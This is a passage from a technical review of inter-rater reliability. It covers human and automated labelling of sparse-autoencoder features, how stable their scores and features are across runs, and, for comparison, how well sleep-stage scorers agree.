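The most complete agreement figures come from people who rated machine-written descriptions. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes three descriptions of each feature: one of the texts that activate it, one of the words the model becomes more likely to produce when the feature is turned up, and one of how the two are connected. For one feature of Gemma-2-2B, the agent found that mentions of tourism activated it and that turning it up made the model more likely to name destinations such as Malibu and Kauai.

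Two researchers with SAE experience rated the descriptions of 40 features without seeing the system's scores or each other's answers. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated how plausible the connecting explanation was, and 4 or more counted as a pass. They agreed on pass or fail for 37 of the 40 features (92.5%, κ = 0.826). On the full scale, quadratically weighted κ was 0.841.

These are high values, but 40 features is a small sample. The agreement and κ imply a chance agreement of 0.57, so the standard error of κ is 0.097 and its 95% interval runs from about 0.64 to 1.0. This interval is approximate because the formula works poorly with only three disagreements. Liu and colleagues also chose the features to cover low, middle and high system scores. This is a sensible way to test a scoring system, but it spreads out the ratings, which tends to make κ higher than it would be in a random sample,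 where most of the explanations would probably pass.

The annotators also classified the relationship between the description of a feature's activating texts and the description of its output as equivalence, a shift to a related concept, or a break with no supported connection. They agreed on only 70% of the features, with a κ of 0.576 (interval about 0.38 to 0.78).

The chance term calculated from those two numbers is 0.29, whereas it would be 0.33 for two raters who used the three categories equally often. If the annotators used only these three categories, a value below 0.33 is possible only if they favored different ones. Given the possible counts, nearly all of the 12 disagreements must have gone the same way, with one annotator choosing, say, "shift" where the other chose "break". The two seem to have applied different boundaries between the categories. A more precise definition might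 remove much of that disagreement, though it would do little to reduce careless errors.

The annotators also rated how well the descriptions of the activating texts and of the output fitted the evidence. Liu and colleagues don't report agreement on either rating, although rating the descriptions of the activating texts is the closest the study comes to judging an ordinary feature label.

Other rating studies were designed to compare SAEs, so they provide little information about the raters. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate whether features were interpretable by answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". The raters didn't know which type of SAE a feature came from. Five people rated 150 features of one model and seven rated 192 of another, which works out to one rater per feature.

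The researchers compared the two types of SAE within each rater's own answers. This keeps a lenient rater from distorting the result, but it can't show whether a second rater would have given the same answer. On a scale where "no" is 0 and "yes" is 2, the new type scored 0.13 higher, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. Working out how much of that uncertainty came from the raters and how much from the features would require at least some features with two ratings.

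*Jumping Ahead* (2024) used the same three answers with five raters and 81 SAEs, and found similar distributions of answers across three types of SAE. Distributions can be similar even when raters agree very little about individual features, because two raters can each call 60% of features interpretable but not the same 60%.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the researchers inspected 30 features per SAE together. Discussing a feature may well produce better judgments, but it leaves no independent answers to compare. They acknowledged that their method relied heavily on subjective judgment, and they expected errors in both directions.

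Some raters contradict themselves. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), paid online workers looked at ten images that activated a neuron, rated four descriptions of it from 1 to 5, and then picked the best one. In about a quarter of the responses, they picked a description they had rated lower than another. The researchers discarded those responses, which is reasonable for comparing labeling methods but makes the workers look more consistent than they were.

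### A bias that raters can share

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the earlier human studies of SAE features. The annotators were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, recruited from ARENA's Slack channel. For each feature or neuron of Pythia-70M, a small language model, they saw the texts and tokens that activated it and the tokens whose probability changed most when it was switched off. They then described it and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8 and randomly chosen neurons 32.6. Features that mattered most to a classifier of people's professions averaged 81.5.

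Marks and colleagues published these averages without a measure of agreement, but they noticed a common error. Annotators often described a feature by its topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked its grammar, such as "plural nouns". This omission mattered because the project was partly about grammar. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports that "plural nouns" was the most common label in the project's own expert annotations.

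Suppose a feature is active on plural nouns, and most of the examples on the screen come from political news. Two annotators might both write "text about politics" and agree perfectly, while a third who notices the grammar would look unreliable. Agreement statistics can't detect an error that all the annotators make, and the task makes this one more likely, because a topic is easier to spot than a part of speech when someone skims a page of excerpts. Marks and colleagues suggested testing different instructions. They also expected a random sample of people to vary more than their recruits did, so a shared background may be another reason specialists agree.

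### Writing a label

The largest set of independently written labels describes vision models, where neurons and features are active on parts of images. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) collected descriptions of about 20,000 neurons from seven models. For each neuron, three online workers each saw the 15 images that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted, and wrote a one-sentence summary. Workers first had to pass a short qualification test, and each description took about 30 seconds.

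For one neuron, the three descriptions were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". They share no words, yet all three could come from the same set of pictures. One person listed objects, another named what the objects had in common, and the third may have noticed only the snakes.

Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two sentences by meaning. Average agreement between people was between 0.17 and 0.27 for each model. They also trained a model called MILAN on the human descriptions. Its labels for new neurons from the same networks scored between 0.28 and 0.52 against the human ones. In every network for which both figures exist, MILAN's labels agreed with the human descriptions more than those descriptions agreed with one another. This may be partly because each MILAN label had three human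 descriptions to match. But MILAN also wrote shorter descriptions than people did, with a much smaller vocabulary, and a vague description rarely differs much from what a person would write.

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* tests how well a vague label can score. It takes 103 neurons from one of the networks, chosen because at least two of their three human descriptions were similar, and compares those descriptions with labels from several methods, one of which labels every neuron "depictions". The table shows the labels' average similarity to the human descriptions under three measures, each based on a different language or image-and-text model.

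| Label | CLIP | MPNet | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's description | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |
| MILAN's description | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
| "Depictions", for every neuron | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |

The word "depictions", which carries no information about the neuron, scores higher than MILAN on all three similarity measures. On MPNet, it is twice as similar to the human descriptions as they are to one another. The researchers concluded that the descriptions are too noisy to serve as a standard for labels. The results cast at least as much doubt on the similarity measures, since a measure that scores "depictions" above a second person's description can't distinguish agreement from vagueness.

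The numbers are also hard to compare across studies. Descriptions of neurons in this network have a BERTScore of about 0.2 in the 2022 study and 0.85 in the other. Probably only the 2022 study rescaled BERTScore so that unrelated sentences score near zero, which is a common option.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a similar design for features from an SAE-like network trained on a vision model. Four people and two language models each described 100 features from sets of four generated images, without knowing which of three methods produced the images. The researchers converted the descriptions into CLIP vectors and measured their spread, giving more weight to descriptions of images the rater found clear.

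The spread of descriptions ranged from 0.251 to 0.292 across methods. The method with the lowest spread also had the highest clarity ratings, with a human average of 2.92 out of 4 against less than 2 for the others. This suggests that clearer evidence makes descriptions somewhat more alike, and so that people disagree partly because of what they are shown. But the measure pools people with language models, and there is no figure for descriptions of *different* features, so it isn't clear whether 0.251 means close agreement or hardly any.

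No published study of language models appears to have had several people write labels independently for the same features and then measured how well the labels match. Some have come close. The annotators in Marks and colleagues' study and the raters in *Jumping Ahead* wrote descriptions as well as ratings, and the three annotators for *C²R* did the explainer's job, but the published results concern ratings and predictions.

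Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Workers were paid eight cents for each of the roughly 60,000 descriptions of vision neurons, less than $5,000 in total. Reading text takes longer than looking at pictures, and experienced raters cost more, but a few hundred features with three labels each would be enough for a first estimate. Researchers would have to compare the labels by matching them or applying them to new texts, because a similarity score could be high just because all three labels are equally vague. Until someone does this, researchers can't compare the disagreement between two explainers labeling the same feature with the disagreement between people.

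## How reproducible automated labels and their scores are

An automated pipeline is easier to test than a person because a researcher can rerun it with one setting changed, and it keeps no memory of the first run. Van der Ben and colleagues did this with two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model about fifty times larger. For most experiments they used one SAE per model, with 16,384 and 65,536 features respectively, and aimed for about 250 active features each time.

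### Changing one setting at a time

In the basic setup, the explainer was given the ten excerpts that activated a feature most, out of 10,000 from the Pile, a mixed text collection. Google's Gemini Flash was both the explainer and the judge model. The researchers then made four changes, one at a time. They replaced the Pile with cleaned web text (C4), Wikipedia or computer code. They drew ten excerpts at random, five times, from the 100 that activated a feature most. They had GPT-4o-mini write the labels. They had Gemini Flash paraphrase each label three times.

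They scored the labels by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, the judge model rates how clearly each text expresses the label, and the score is high if the texts that clearly express it also have the strongest activations.

The table gives the ICC for each combination, with Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second. Van der Ben and colleagues count values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or higher as good.

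| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Except with fuzzing, a label's score depends little on its wording and heavily on the texts used to test it. For one feature of Pythia-160M, three of five draws produced the label "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", with simulation scores of 0.73, 0.25 and −0.01. Since the label was the same, the difference must have come from the test texts. Researchers therefore can't tell whether scores are stable by checking whether the labels stay similar, although that would take far fewer resources.

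### Steady averages and shuffled rankings

Average scores can hide this kind of instability. Suppose a pipeline scores five features twice, with different draws of texts.

| Feature | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The average and the spread are the same in both draws, but the correlation between the draws is zero. A researcher looking for the two best labels would choose A and B after the first draw but C and D after the second.

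Top-$k$ overlap measures this directly. It takes the $k$ highest-scoring features from each of two runs and divides the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. For two random lists from $N$ features, the expected value is about $k/(2N-k)$, or 0.02 for lists of ten from 250 features. Van der Ben and colleagues divide the observed overlap by this chance value and call the result the lift. With 250 features, two lists of ten have a lift of 2.6 if they share one feature and 49 if they are identical.

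When the researchers redrew the texts, the ten features with the highest simulation scores stayed on the list no more often than chance would predict, with a lift of 0.8 on Pythia-160M and 1.0 on Apertus-8B. When they paraphrased the labels, the top ten by detection score had a lift of about 43 on both models, which means roughly nine of the ten features stayed on the list.

The ICC can be high even when the lift is low. After a change of explainer, detection scores on Pythia-160M had an ICC of 0.75, but the two top-ten lists shared only one feature. Ties may explain this. Detection used ten active and ten inactive texts, so scores moved in steps of 0.05, and many of the top features probably had the same score.

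Studies that report only averages can't reveal such reshuffling. *SAEExplainer* (2026) introduces a specially trained explainer and tests it with four random seeds on Gemma-2-9B. Its three main label scores averaged between 41 and 78, with standard deviations below two points. This is good evidence that average quality is stable, but the same features may not have scored well each time.

### Pipeline choices against SAE design

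Researchers often use label scores to decide which type of SAE is better, so van der Ben and colleagues also compared the effect of the pipeline with the effect of the SAE's architecture. They treated each score as a sum of independent parts:

$$s = \mu + \alpha_{feature} + \beta_{corpus} + \gamma_{draw} + \delta_{explainer} + \epsilon_{architecture}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The results also include a part for paraphrasing. The variance of each part measures how much scores would vary if only that part changed. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 50% of the variance, the corpus for 38% and the architecture for 2%. The architecture's largest share was 15%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 46%.

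These shares add up to about 100% without any share for differences between features, although the statistical model has a term for them. They therefore compare the pipeline with the architecture but don't show how much of a score reflects the feature itself. The researchers' test also compares the combined share of four pipeline choices with that of one architecture term, which favors their conclusion. The conclusion still holds because, for every score on both models, at least one pipeline choice alone had a larger share than the architecture.

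Average scores for the same SAE can differ between experiments. On Apertus-8B, detection averaged 0.70 for one type of SAE and 0.62 for the other two, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. But the first SAE averaged 0.62 in the experiment on explainers, apparently with the same explainer, judge model and corpus. If two papers had reported 0.70 and 0.62 for two SAEs, readers could easily have mistaken the difference for an improvement in design.

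### How far the low figures can be trusted

A low ICC may only mean that the features hardly differ, as with Tinsley and Weiss's similar counselors. This matters a lot for the detection scores under redraws, which had a standard deviation of only about 0.05 across features. Together with the ICC, this implies that a feature's score typically moved by about 0.05 from one draw to another, or one changed answer out of twenty. These small changes were enough to scramble the ranking because the features' scores were so close together.

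The same effect produces an odd result on Apertus-8B, where detection scores had a higher ICC across four corpora (0.41) than across redraws from one corpus (0.07). This is odd because a new corpus also brings new texts, so it should change scores at least as much as a redraw does. The detection scores were about three times as spread out in the corpus experiment, and a wider spread raises the ICC.

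Simulation scores varied widely, so a narrow spread can't explain their low ICC. The average score also varied across the five draws, from −0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia-160M and from −0.13 to 0.46 on Apertus-8B, and ranking the draws by average score gave the same order on both models. If the texts had varied independently for each of the roughly 240 features, chance would have moved the average by only about 0.02, so something common to all features must have changed between draws. Perhaps each random seed picked the same positions from every feature's ranked list of texts.

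For redraws, van der Ben and colleagues used a version of the ICC that counts such shared shifts as error. Without those shifts, the ICC would be about 0.12 for Pythia-160M and 0.04 for Apertus-8B, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads. So even after this correction, the simulation scores of individual features were mostly noise.

But this may not hold for simulation in general. The researchers define the score token by token, but in their published prompt they ask the judge model for one number per text. A correlation across a few texts is much noisier than one across hundreds of tokens.

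Fuzzing had the highest ICC of the four scores under redraws and the most repeatable top ten, although Van der Ben and colleagues call it unreliable under every change. Its more serious problem is its average score, which stayed between 0.51 and 0.57, little better than guessing. The judge model could barely do the task, so there was little real difference between features for any reliability statistic to detect.

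Some of the variation between corpora is probably real specialization. One Pythia-160M feature got labels about bacteria and diseases on three corpora, and about computer viruses on code. Its simulation score stayed between 0.69 and 0.88, and it may well respond to a broader idea of infection. Another feature got the label "Descriptions of products, services, or technical processes" on the Pile and "Disclosures, revelations, or directives" on Wikipedia, where its simulation score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that specialization can't easily explain why scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections. To separate specialization from the effect of which texts were drawn, a study would need to compare the change between corpora with the change between redraws from each corpus, using the same features and number of texts.

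### Other judge models and newer ones

Gemini Flash was the judge model in every experiment, so the study can't show how much scores depend on the judge. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases, which might have suited it as a judge. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the labels, and the ICC was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection.

Liu and colleagues compared two much newer judge models on 250 features from SAEs trained on Google's Gemma models. GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on pass or fail 87% of the time when scoring a feature's effect on output, and 80% of the time when scoring the explanation linking input to output. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement. These are also different kinds of scores from detection and simulation scores.

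No published study appears to have repeated the redraws with this generation of models. A stronger judge model would probably make fewer mistakes on a given set of texts, but it wouldn't remove the differences between sets. Those differences can be less damaging than in van der Ben and colleagues' study. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a paper on cues that let a rule score well without the label, reports a rank correlation of 0.73 between features' scores on two sets of test items.

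### The Stability Check and the reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check that researchers can run before they interpret label scores. The check repeats the evaluation several times, changing one factor (by default the random draw), and computes the ICC and the top-k lift. Scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift is at least 2, which is only a minimum condition for comparing them. When the random draw changes, all four scores fail on both models because none reaches an ICC of 0.5.

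The lift threshold is too lenient for choosing individual features. With 250 features, two top-ten lists that share only one feature have a lift of 2.6 and pass. The ICC threshold is too strict when features differ little in score, as with the detection scores. Reporting the typical change in a feature's score between runs would also help, because readers could compare it with the differences they care about.

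Scores that fail can often be improved by averaging. If the errors in different draws are independent, the average of $m$ draws has an ICC of

$$ICC_m = \frac{m \cdot ICC}{1 + (m-1)\,ICC}$$

Detection would need about 14 draws on Pythia-160M and 40 on Apertus-8B to reach 0.75 under redraws. Using more texts in each draw should also help, since 20 is very few.

The accompanying Minimum Reporting Checklist has five items:

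- the corpus, with its name, size and type of text
- the number of active examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

The list should also include the judge model and its prompt, because the judge's answers determine the score and the study never varied the model or the prompt.

### Features that don't reappear

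All these experiments keep the SAE fixed. If someone trains another SAE on the same data, a labeled feature may be missing from the new SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed that set their initial weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs one to one to make the pairs' directions as similar as possible, once using the weights that detect a feature and once using the weights that rebuild the activations. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 each time, where 1 means an identical direction.

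SAEs with about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even across nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. This is like two sleep laboratories each deriving a list of stages from the same recordings and finding that fewer than half of the stages match.

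A high label score doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear in another SAE. Paulo and Belrose used Llama 3.1 70b to write the labels and score them. Features that appeared in more SAEs scored higher on average, but some that appeared in only one also scored well. One such feature, labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", had a detection score of 0.87. Its closest available match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the two directions had a similarity of only 0.10.

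Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. For SAEs with 16,384 features on the same small model, they report an average similarity of about 0.80 between paired features. The 0.80 is an average, while the 42% is the share of pairs above a strict threshold, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Their SAEs were also half the size and trained on a different part of the model, and they chose the settings that gave the highest consistency.

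The studies conflict on which design is most stable. Song and colleagues got the best results from TopK SAEs, which allow only a fixed number of active features per token. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than the older ReLU design, which penalizes activity. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also found ReLU more stable on GPT-2, though its reconstruction was less accurate. The ranking probably depends on how researchers tune the designs.

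Dictionary size seems to matter more consistently. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 92% of features matched across seeds in its Gemini SAEs with 512 features, 87% with 4,096 and 55% with 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93% matched across five seeds in SAEs with only 15 features for whole sentences from the model ORZ-7B. Anyone who wants to label features therefore faces a trade-off, because larger dictionaries contain more specific features but a smaller share of them seems to match across seeds.

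Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another SAE. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and, for each feature, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training shrank this unstable group until its share leveled off at about 8%.

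The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones, and removing them damaged the reconstruction much less. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy using only the labels.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, as a group, covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they are not necessarily random noise. Two SAEs may divide that region differently, just as two people can describe the same flat surface with different pairs of axes. In a synthetic test with 100 known features, the 80 that had independent directions reappeared almost every time, while the 20 that lay in one plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The test shows that dividing a region differently can make features unstable, but not that this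 explains every unstable feature in a real model. Where it does, it may be better to label the region than each feature within it.

Features whose directions match across runs tend to get similar labels. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of paired features' labels from 1 to 10. The average was 8.3 for pairs with a direction similarity of at least 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs, although each average came from only 20 pairs. The rarest features, active at most about twice per million tokens, again matched least well across runs, with an average direction similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones.

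*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error. Song and colleagues found that two or three training runs are enough to estimate a dictionary's average consistency. But this average is weak evidence about any one feature, so anyone relying on a single label should check whether its feature has a counterpart in the other runs.

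## What written rules and training achieved in sleep scoring

Sleep laboratories share a manual, train their scorers and test them regularly. Scorers now agree on most of the night, but two from different laboratories still disagree on about one epoch in five.

### How a scoring manual works

Scorers following a manual label sleep in fixed epochs, so they never disagree about where one item ends and the next begins. Breathing events don't come in fixed units, so scorers decide for themselves where each event starts and stops.

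Within an epoch, the scorer looks for visible signs rather than judging how deeply the person is asleep. Besides the spindle, one sign of N2 is the K complex, a large wave that swings negative and then positive. When a sign is missing, scorers can sometimes use a substitute. Some people produce no visible alpha rhythm when awake, but scorers can still recognize stage W by their eye blinks or the eye movements of reading, according to *Technical notes for digital polysomnography recording in sleep medicine practice*.

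Many signs vary in degree, so the manual sets thresholds, such as the minimum height of a slow wave. It also has rules for stretches without any sign. *Sleep Staging and Respiratory Scoring of Polysomnograms* describes one from the 1968 manual, the three-minute rule. If a spindle appears and the next spindle or K complex follows within three minutes, the scorer labels the epochs in between as stage 2. If the gap is longer, the scorer labels them as stage 1. After an arousal, a brief shift to faster brain activity, the scorer returns to stage 1 until another spindle or K complex appears. When signs conflict, the scorer chooses the dominant stage by default.

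A feature label usually comes without such written rules or training. The label "words for lateness" gives a rater something to look for, but it doesn't specify whether to rate single words or whole excerpts, how late something must be, or what to do with a text that mentions lateness only in passing.

### The N3 rule on a borderline epoch

For an epoch to be scored N3, slow waves must fill at least 20% of it, or six seconds. According to *Is it time to revisit the scoring of slow wave (N3) sleep?*, a wave counts toward that total only if it reaches 75 microvolts and has a frequency of 0.5 to 2 Hz. The 1968 manual used the same 20% minimum for stage 3. Its instructions, quoted in Sleep Review's *Scoring Delta Sleep in the Elderly*, told scorers to measure a wave's height from its lowest to its highest point and to leave the faster activity between slow waves out of the total. They required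 wave-by-wave measurement only when an epoch was close to the limit.

*Interrater agreement between American and Chinese sleep centers* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows an epoch of this kind. Its slow waves last about 5.5 to 6 seconds in total, and their edges are blurred. The Chinese center staged it as N2 and the American center as N3.

In such an epoch, two scorers can both follow the rule and still choose different stages because their measurements differ slightly. Suppose the epoch contains five slow waves. One scorer measures each at 1.1 seconds, gets a total of 5.5 seconds, or 18% of the epoch, and stays with N2. The other places the start of each wave a tenth of a second earlier, gets 6.0 seconds, or exactly 20%, and chooses N3. The height of a single wave could matter just as much, because a wave of 76 microvolts adds its full length to the total while one of 74 adds nothing.

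Deng and colleagues inspected 1,177 epochs that one center had staged N2 and the other N3. In 845 of them (72%), the disagreement came from a height, frequency or duration close to a threshold, even though scorers had lines on the screen to help them judge the 75-microvolt threshold. Another 266 looked like mistakes. In the remaining 66, recordings from different places on the head supported different stages. A precise threshold gives everyone the same rule, but scorers who estimate by eye will still disagree near it.

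### Agreement under the old and new manuals

*Interrater reliability for sleep scoring* (Danker-Hopfe, Anderer and colleagues, 2009) tested whether scorers agreed more with the 2007 manual than with the old one. On 72 recordings, 56 of them from healthy people, agreement rose from 80.6% with the old manual to 82.0% with the new one, and κ rose from 0.68 to 0.76.

That rise in κ looks too large for a gain of 1.4 percentage points. Solving the formula for κ gives a chance agreement of 25% with the new manual and 39% with the old one. The old manual had more stages, which should if anything lower chance agreement. If chance agreement had been 25% with both, the old manual's κ would have been 0.74. *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* reports that an earlier study of eight European laboratories also found a κ of 0.68 with the old manual, but those scorers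 agreed on only 76.8% of epochs. Differences in how the researchers averaged κ might explain the mismatch. The percentages are probably the safer guide, and they suggest that the new rules helped a little.

Under the new manual, agreement improved for every stage except N2, where it declined. Danker-Hopfe and colleagues credit the improvement to the manual's use of electrodes at the front, middle and back of the head. They attribute the decline to a new rule under which an arousal can end N2 even if chin muscle tone doesn't rise. Before continuing to score N2, a scorer now has to decide whether there was an arousal, which must last at least three seconds and can be hard to judge. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, a possible arousal lasted roughly three seconds, and the Chinese center chose N1 while the American center stayed with N2.

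*The American Academy of Sleep Medicine inter-scorer reliability program* (Rosenberg and Van Hout, 2013) covered more than 2,500 scorers, most with at least three years of experience. They made more than 3.2 million decisions about 1,800 epochs from nine recordings. On average, they chose the majority's stage 82.6% of the time, but the figure was lower for N3 (67.4%) and N1 (63.0%). Scorers had particular trouble with the last epoch of wake before sleep, the first epoch of N2 after N1, and the first epoch of REM sleep after N2.

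Scorers usually agree more often with a majority than with another individual scorer. *Multicentre sleep-stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project* (Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues, 2023) reports both figures for ten experienced scorers from seven centers who staged the same 50 nights. The scorers matched the majority on 86.3% of epochs, while pairs of scorers matched each other on 79.1%. All ten chose the same stage on 48% of epochs, and κ was 0.71. The 48% is not comparable with figures for pairs, because unanimity gets harder with every added scorer.

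*Interrater reliability of sleep stage scoring* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) pooled 11 studies that had used either manual. The overall κ was 0.76 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.81). For single stages, κ was 0.70 for W, 0.24 for N1, 0.57 for both N2 and N3, and 0.69 for R. The overall κ is higher than every single-stage κ, which would be impossible if they all came from the same data, because an overall κ is a weighted average of the stage values. The likely explanation, from the review *Polysomnography in Transition*, is that seven of the studies provided the overall figure and the other four provided the single-stage figures. The very low κ for N1 therefore comes from only a few studies.

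| Study | Material | Overall | N1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danker-Hopfe and colleagues, new manual | 72 recordings | κ = 0.76 | κ = 0.46 |
| Rosenberg and Van Hout | 1,800 epochs, over 2,500 scorers | 82.6% with majority | 63.0% with majority |
| Deng and colleagues | 40 recordings, two centers | κ = 0.75 | κ = 0.45 |
| Lee and colleagues | 11 studies, both manuals | κ = 0.76 | κ = 0.24 |
| Nikkonen and colleagues | 50 recordings, ten scorers | κ = 0.71 | κ = 0.41 |

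The value of 0.46 for N1 under the new manual comes from Nikkonen and colleagues' summary of earlier work. Their table lists Danker-Hopfe and colleagues' overall κ as 0.86, apparently a misprint, since Nikkonen and colleagues' text and the original abstract both give 0.76. Two other multicenter studies in the table had lower values, 0.63 (Magalang and colleagues, 2013) and 0.57 (Zhang and colleagues, 2015).

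In order of publication, the κ values under the new manual are 0.76, 0.63, 0.57, 0.75 and 0.71. Agreement shows no upward trend, although the AASM revised its manual repeatedly over this period. Differences in patients and methods between the studies could easily hide a small improvement, but probably not a large one.

### Scorers who share a laboratory

Nikkonen and colleagues told all ten scorers to follow the same version of the manual strictly. Three of the seven centers supplied two scorers each, and those three pairs had the highest κ values of all 45 possible pairs, at 0.79, 0.85 and 0.78. If centers made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 3,150. The three pairs averaged 0.81, and the overall κ implies an average of about 0.71 for the other 42. Agreement was therefore about 0.10 higher within laboratories than between them, a larger difference than the gain from the 2007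 rules on any reading of Danker-Hopfe and colleagues' figures.

Scorers from different centers sometimes scored the same recordings very differently. In the pair with the lowest κ, 0.58, one scorer found an average of 127 minutes of deep sleep (N3) per night across the 50 recordings, and the other found 53. Nikkonen and colleagues suggest that some scorers add up the slow waves in an epoch while others judge its overall appearance. Amounts of N1 ranged from about 20 to 60 minutes per night among the ten scorers.

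Such habits can also differ between whole centers, as Deng and colleagues found when they compared a Chinese center with an American one. The Chinese center's score for each epoch was the majority choice of five scorers working independently, while two scorers at the American center agreed on a joint score. The two centers agreed on 82% of 37,642 epochs, and their disagreements leaned strongly in one direction.

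| Boundary | More common disagreement | Epochs | The reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and N1 | Chinese N1, American W | 820 | 165 |
| N1 and N2 | Chinese N1, American N2 | 1,438 | 393 |
| N2 and N3 | Chinese N3, American N2 | 1,811 | 612 |

Random errors would produce roughly equal numbers of disagreements in both directions. Across these three boundaries, the surplus in the more common direction totals 2,899 epochs, or 43% of all disagreements between the centers. This surplus seems to come from the two centers reading the same rules in consistently different ways.

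Agreement was higher within the Chinese center. Deng and colleagues report both percent agreement and κ as 0.86, which is hard to reconcile because κ should be lower when some agreement comes from chance. Given how often each stage occurred, 86% agreement corresponds to a κ of about 0.81, which is still above the 0.75 between centers. This comparison understates the difference, because the between-center κ compared a majority vote with a joint score, and both methods should cancel some of the individual error that remains in single scorers' results.

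These findings make it plausible that scorers in one laboratory can come to agree more with each other while agreeing less with scorers elsewhere. Suppose one team discusses the epoch with blurred slow waves and decides always to count a wave from its first visible rise, while a team at another laboratory chooses a later starting point. Scorers within each team will agree more often, but the two teams will disagree more than before. Neither study followed laboratories over time, however, so they show that centers differ but not whether the differences grow.

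### Reviewing the manual together

Choi, Ha and colleagues (2026) reported the highest agreement, in *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring*. Two technologists and a physician, each with at least ten years of experience, reviewed Version 3 of the manual together and attended a training session. They then scored 30 nights without knowing the patients' diagnoses or one another's scores. Their κ was 0.932 over 28,291 epochs. Even for N1 it was 0.867, more than twice the value Nikkonen and colleagues found.

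Choi and colleagues didn't measure agreement before the joint review, so we can't tell how much the review helped. The three scorers also shared an institutional background and regularly took part in quality programs, so they may have agreed nearly as well without it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and say their result may be an idealized upper bound.

The recordings differed as well. Nikkonen and colleagues cut off the long stretches of wakefulness before and after sleep, which are easy to score and raise agreement. Choi and colleagues don't mention doing this. The 95% interval for their κ is very narrow, from 0.928 to 0.936, because the number of epochs was large. The interval doesn't measure how much κ would vary among teams, because the study had only one team.

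Even this team agreed less when scoring patients with severe sleep apnea, whose sleep is badly fragmented. Their κ fell to 0.859, and one pair of scorers had a κ of 0.787.

*Infant polysomnography reliability* comes closer to testing joint review because it reports agreement before and after the review. Trained scorers first reached κ values of 0.45 to 0.58 for infants' sleep states. The researchers then went through the disagreements and rewrote the criteria to remove ambiguities, and κ on a second set of recordings was 0.68. The second set may have been easier, and the scorers had more practice by then, so we can't attribute all of this sizable improvement to the new wording.

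A convincing experiment would randomly assign scorers to a joint review or to ordinary practice, then have both groups score the same new recordings. It would also compare each group with scorers elsewhere, because otherwise a team that had merely adopted a local convention would appear to have succeeded.

### Regular tests for scorers

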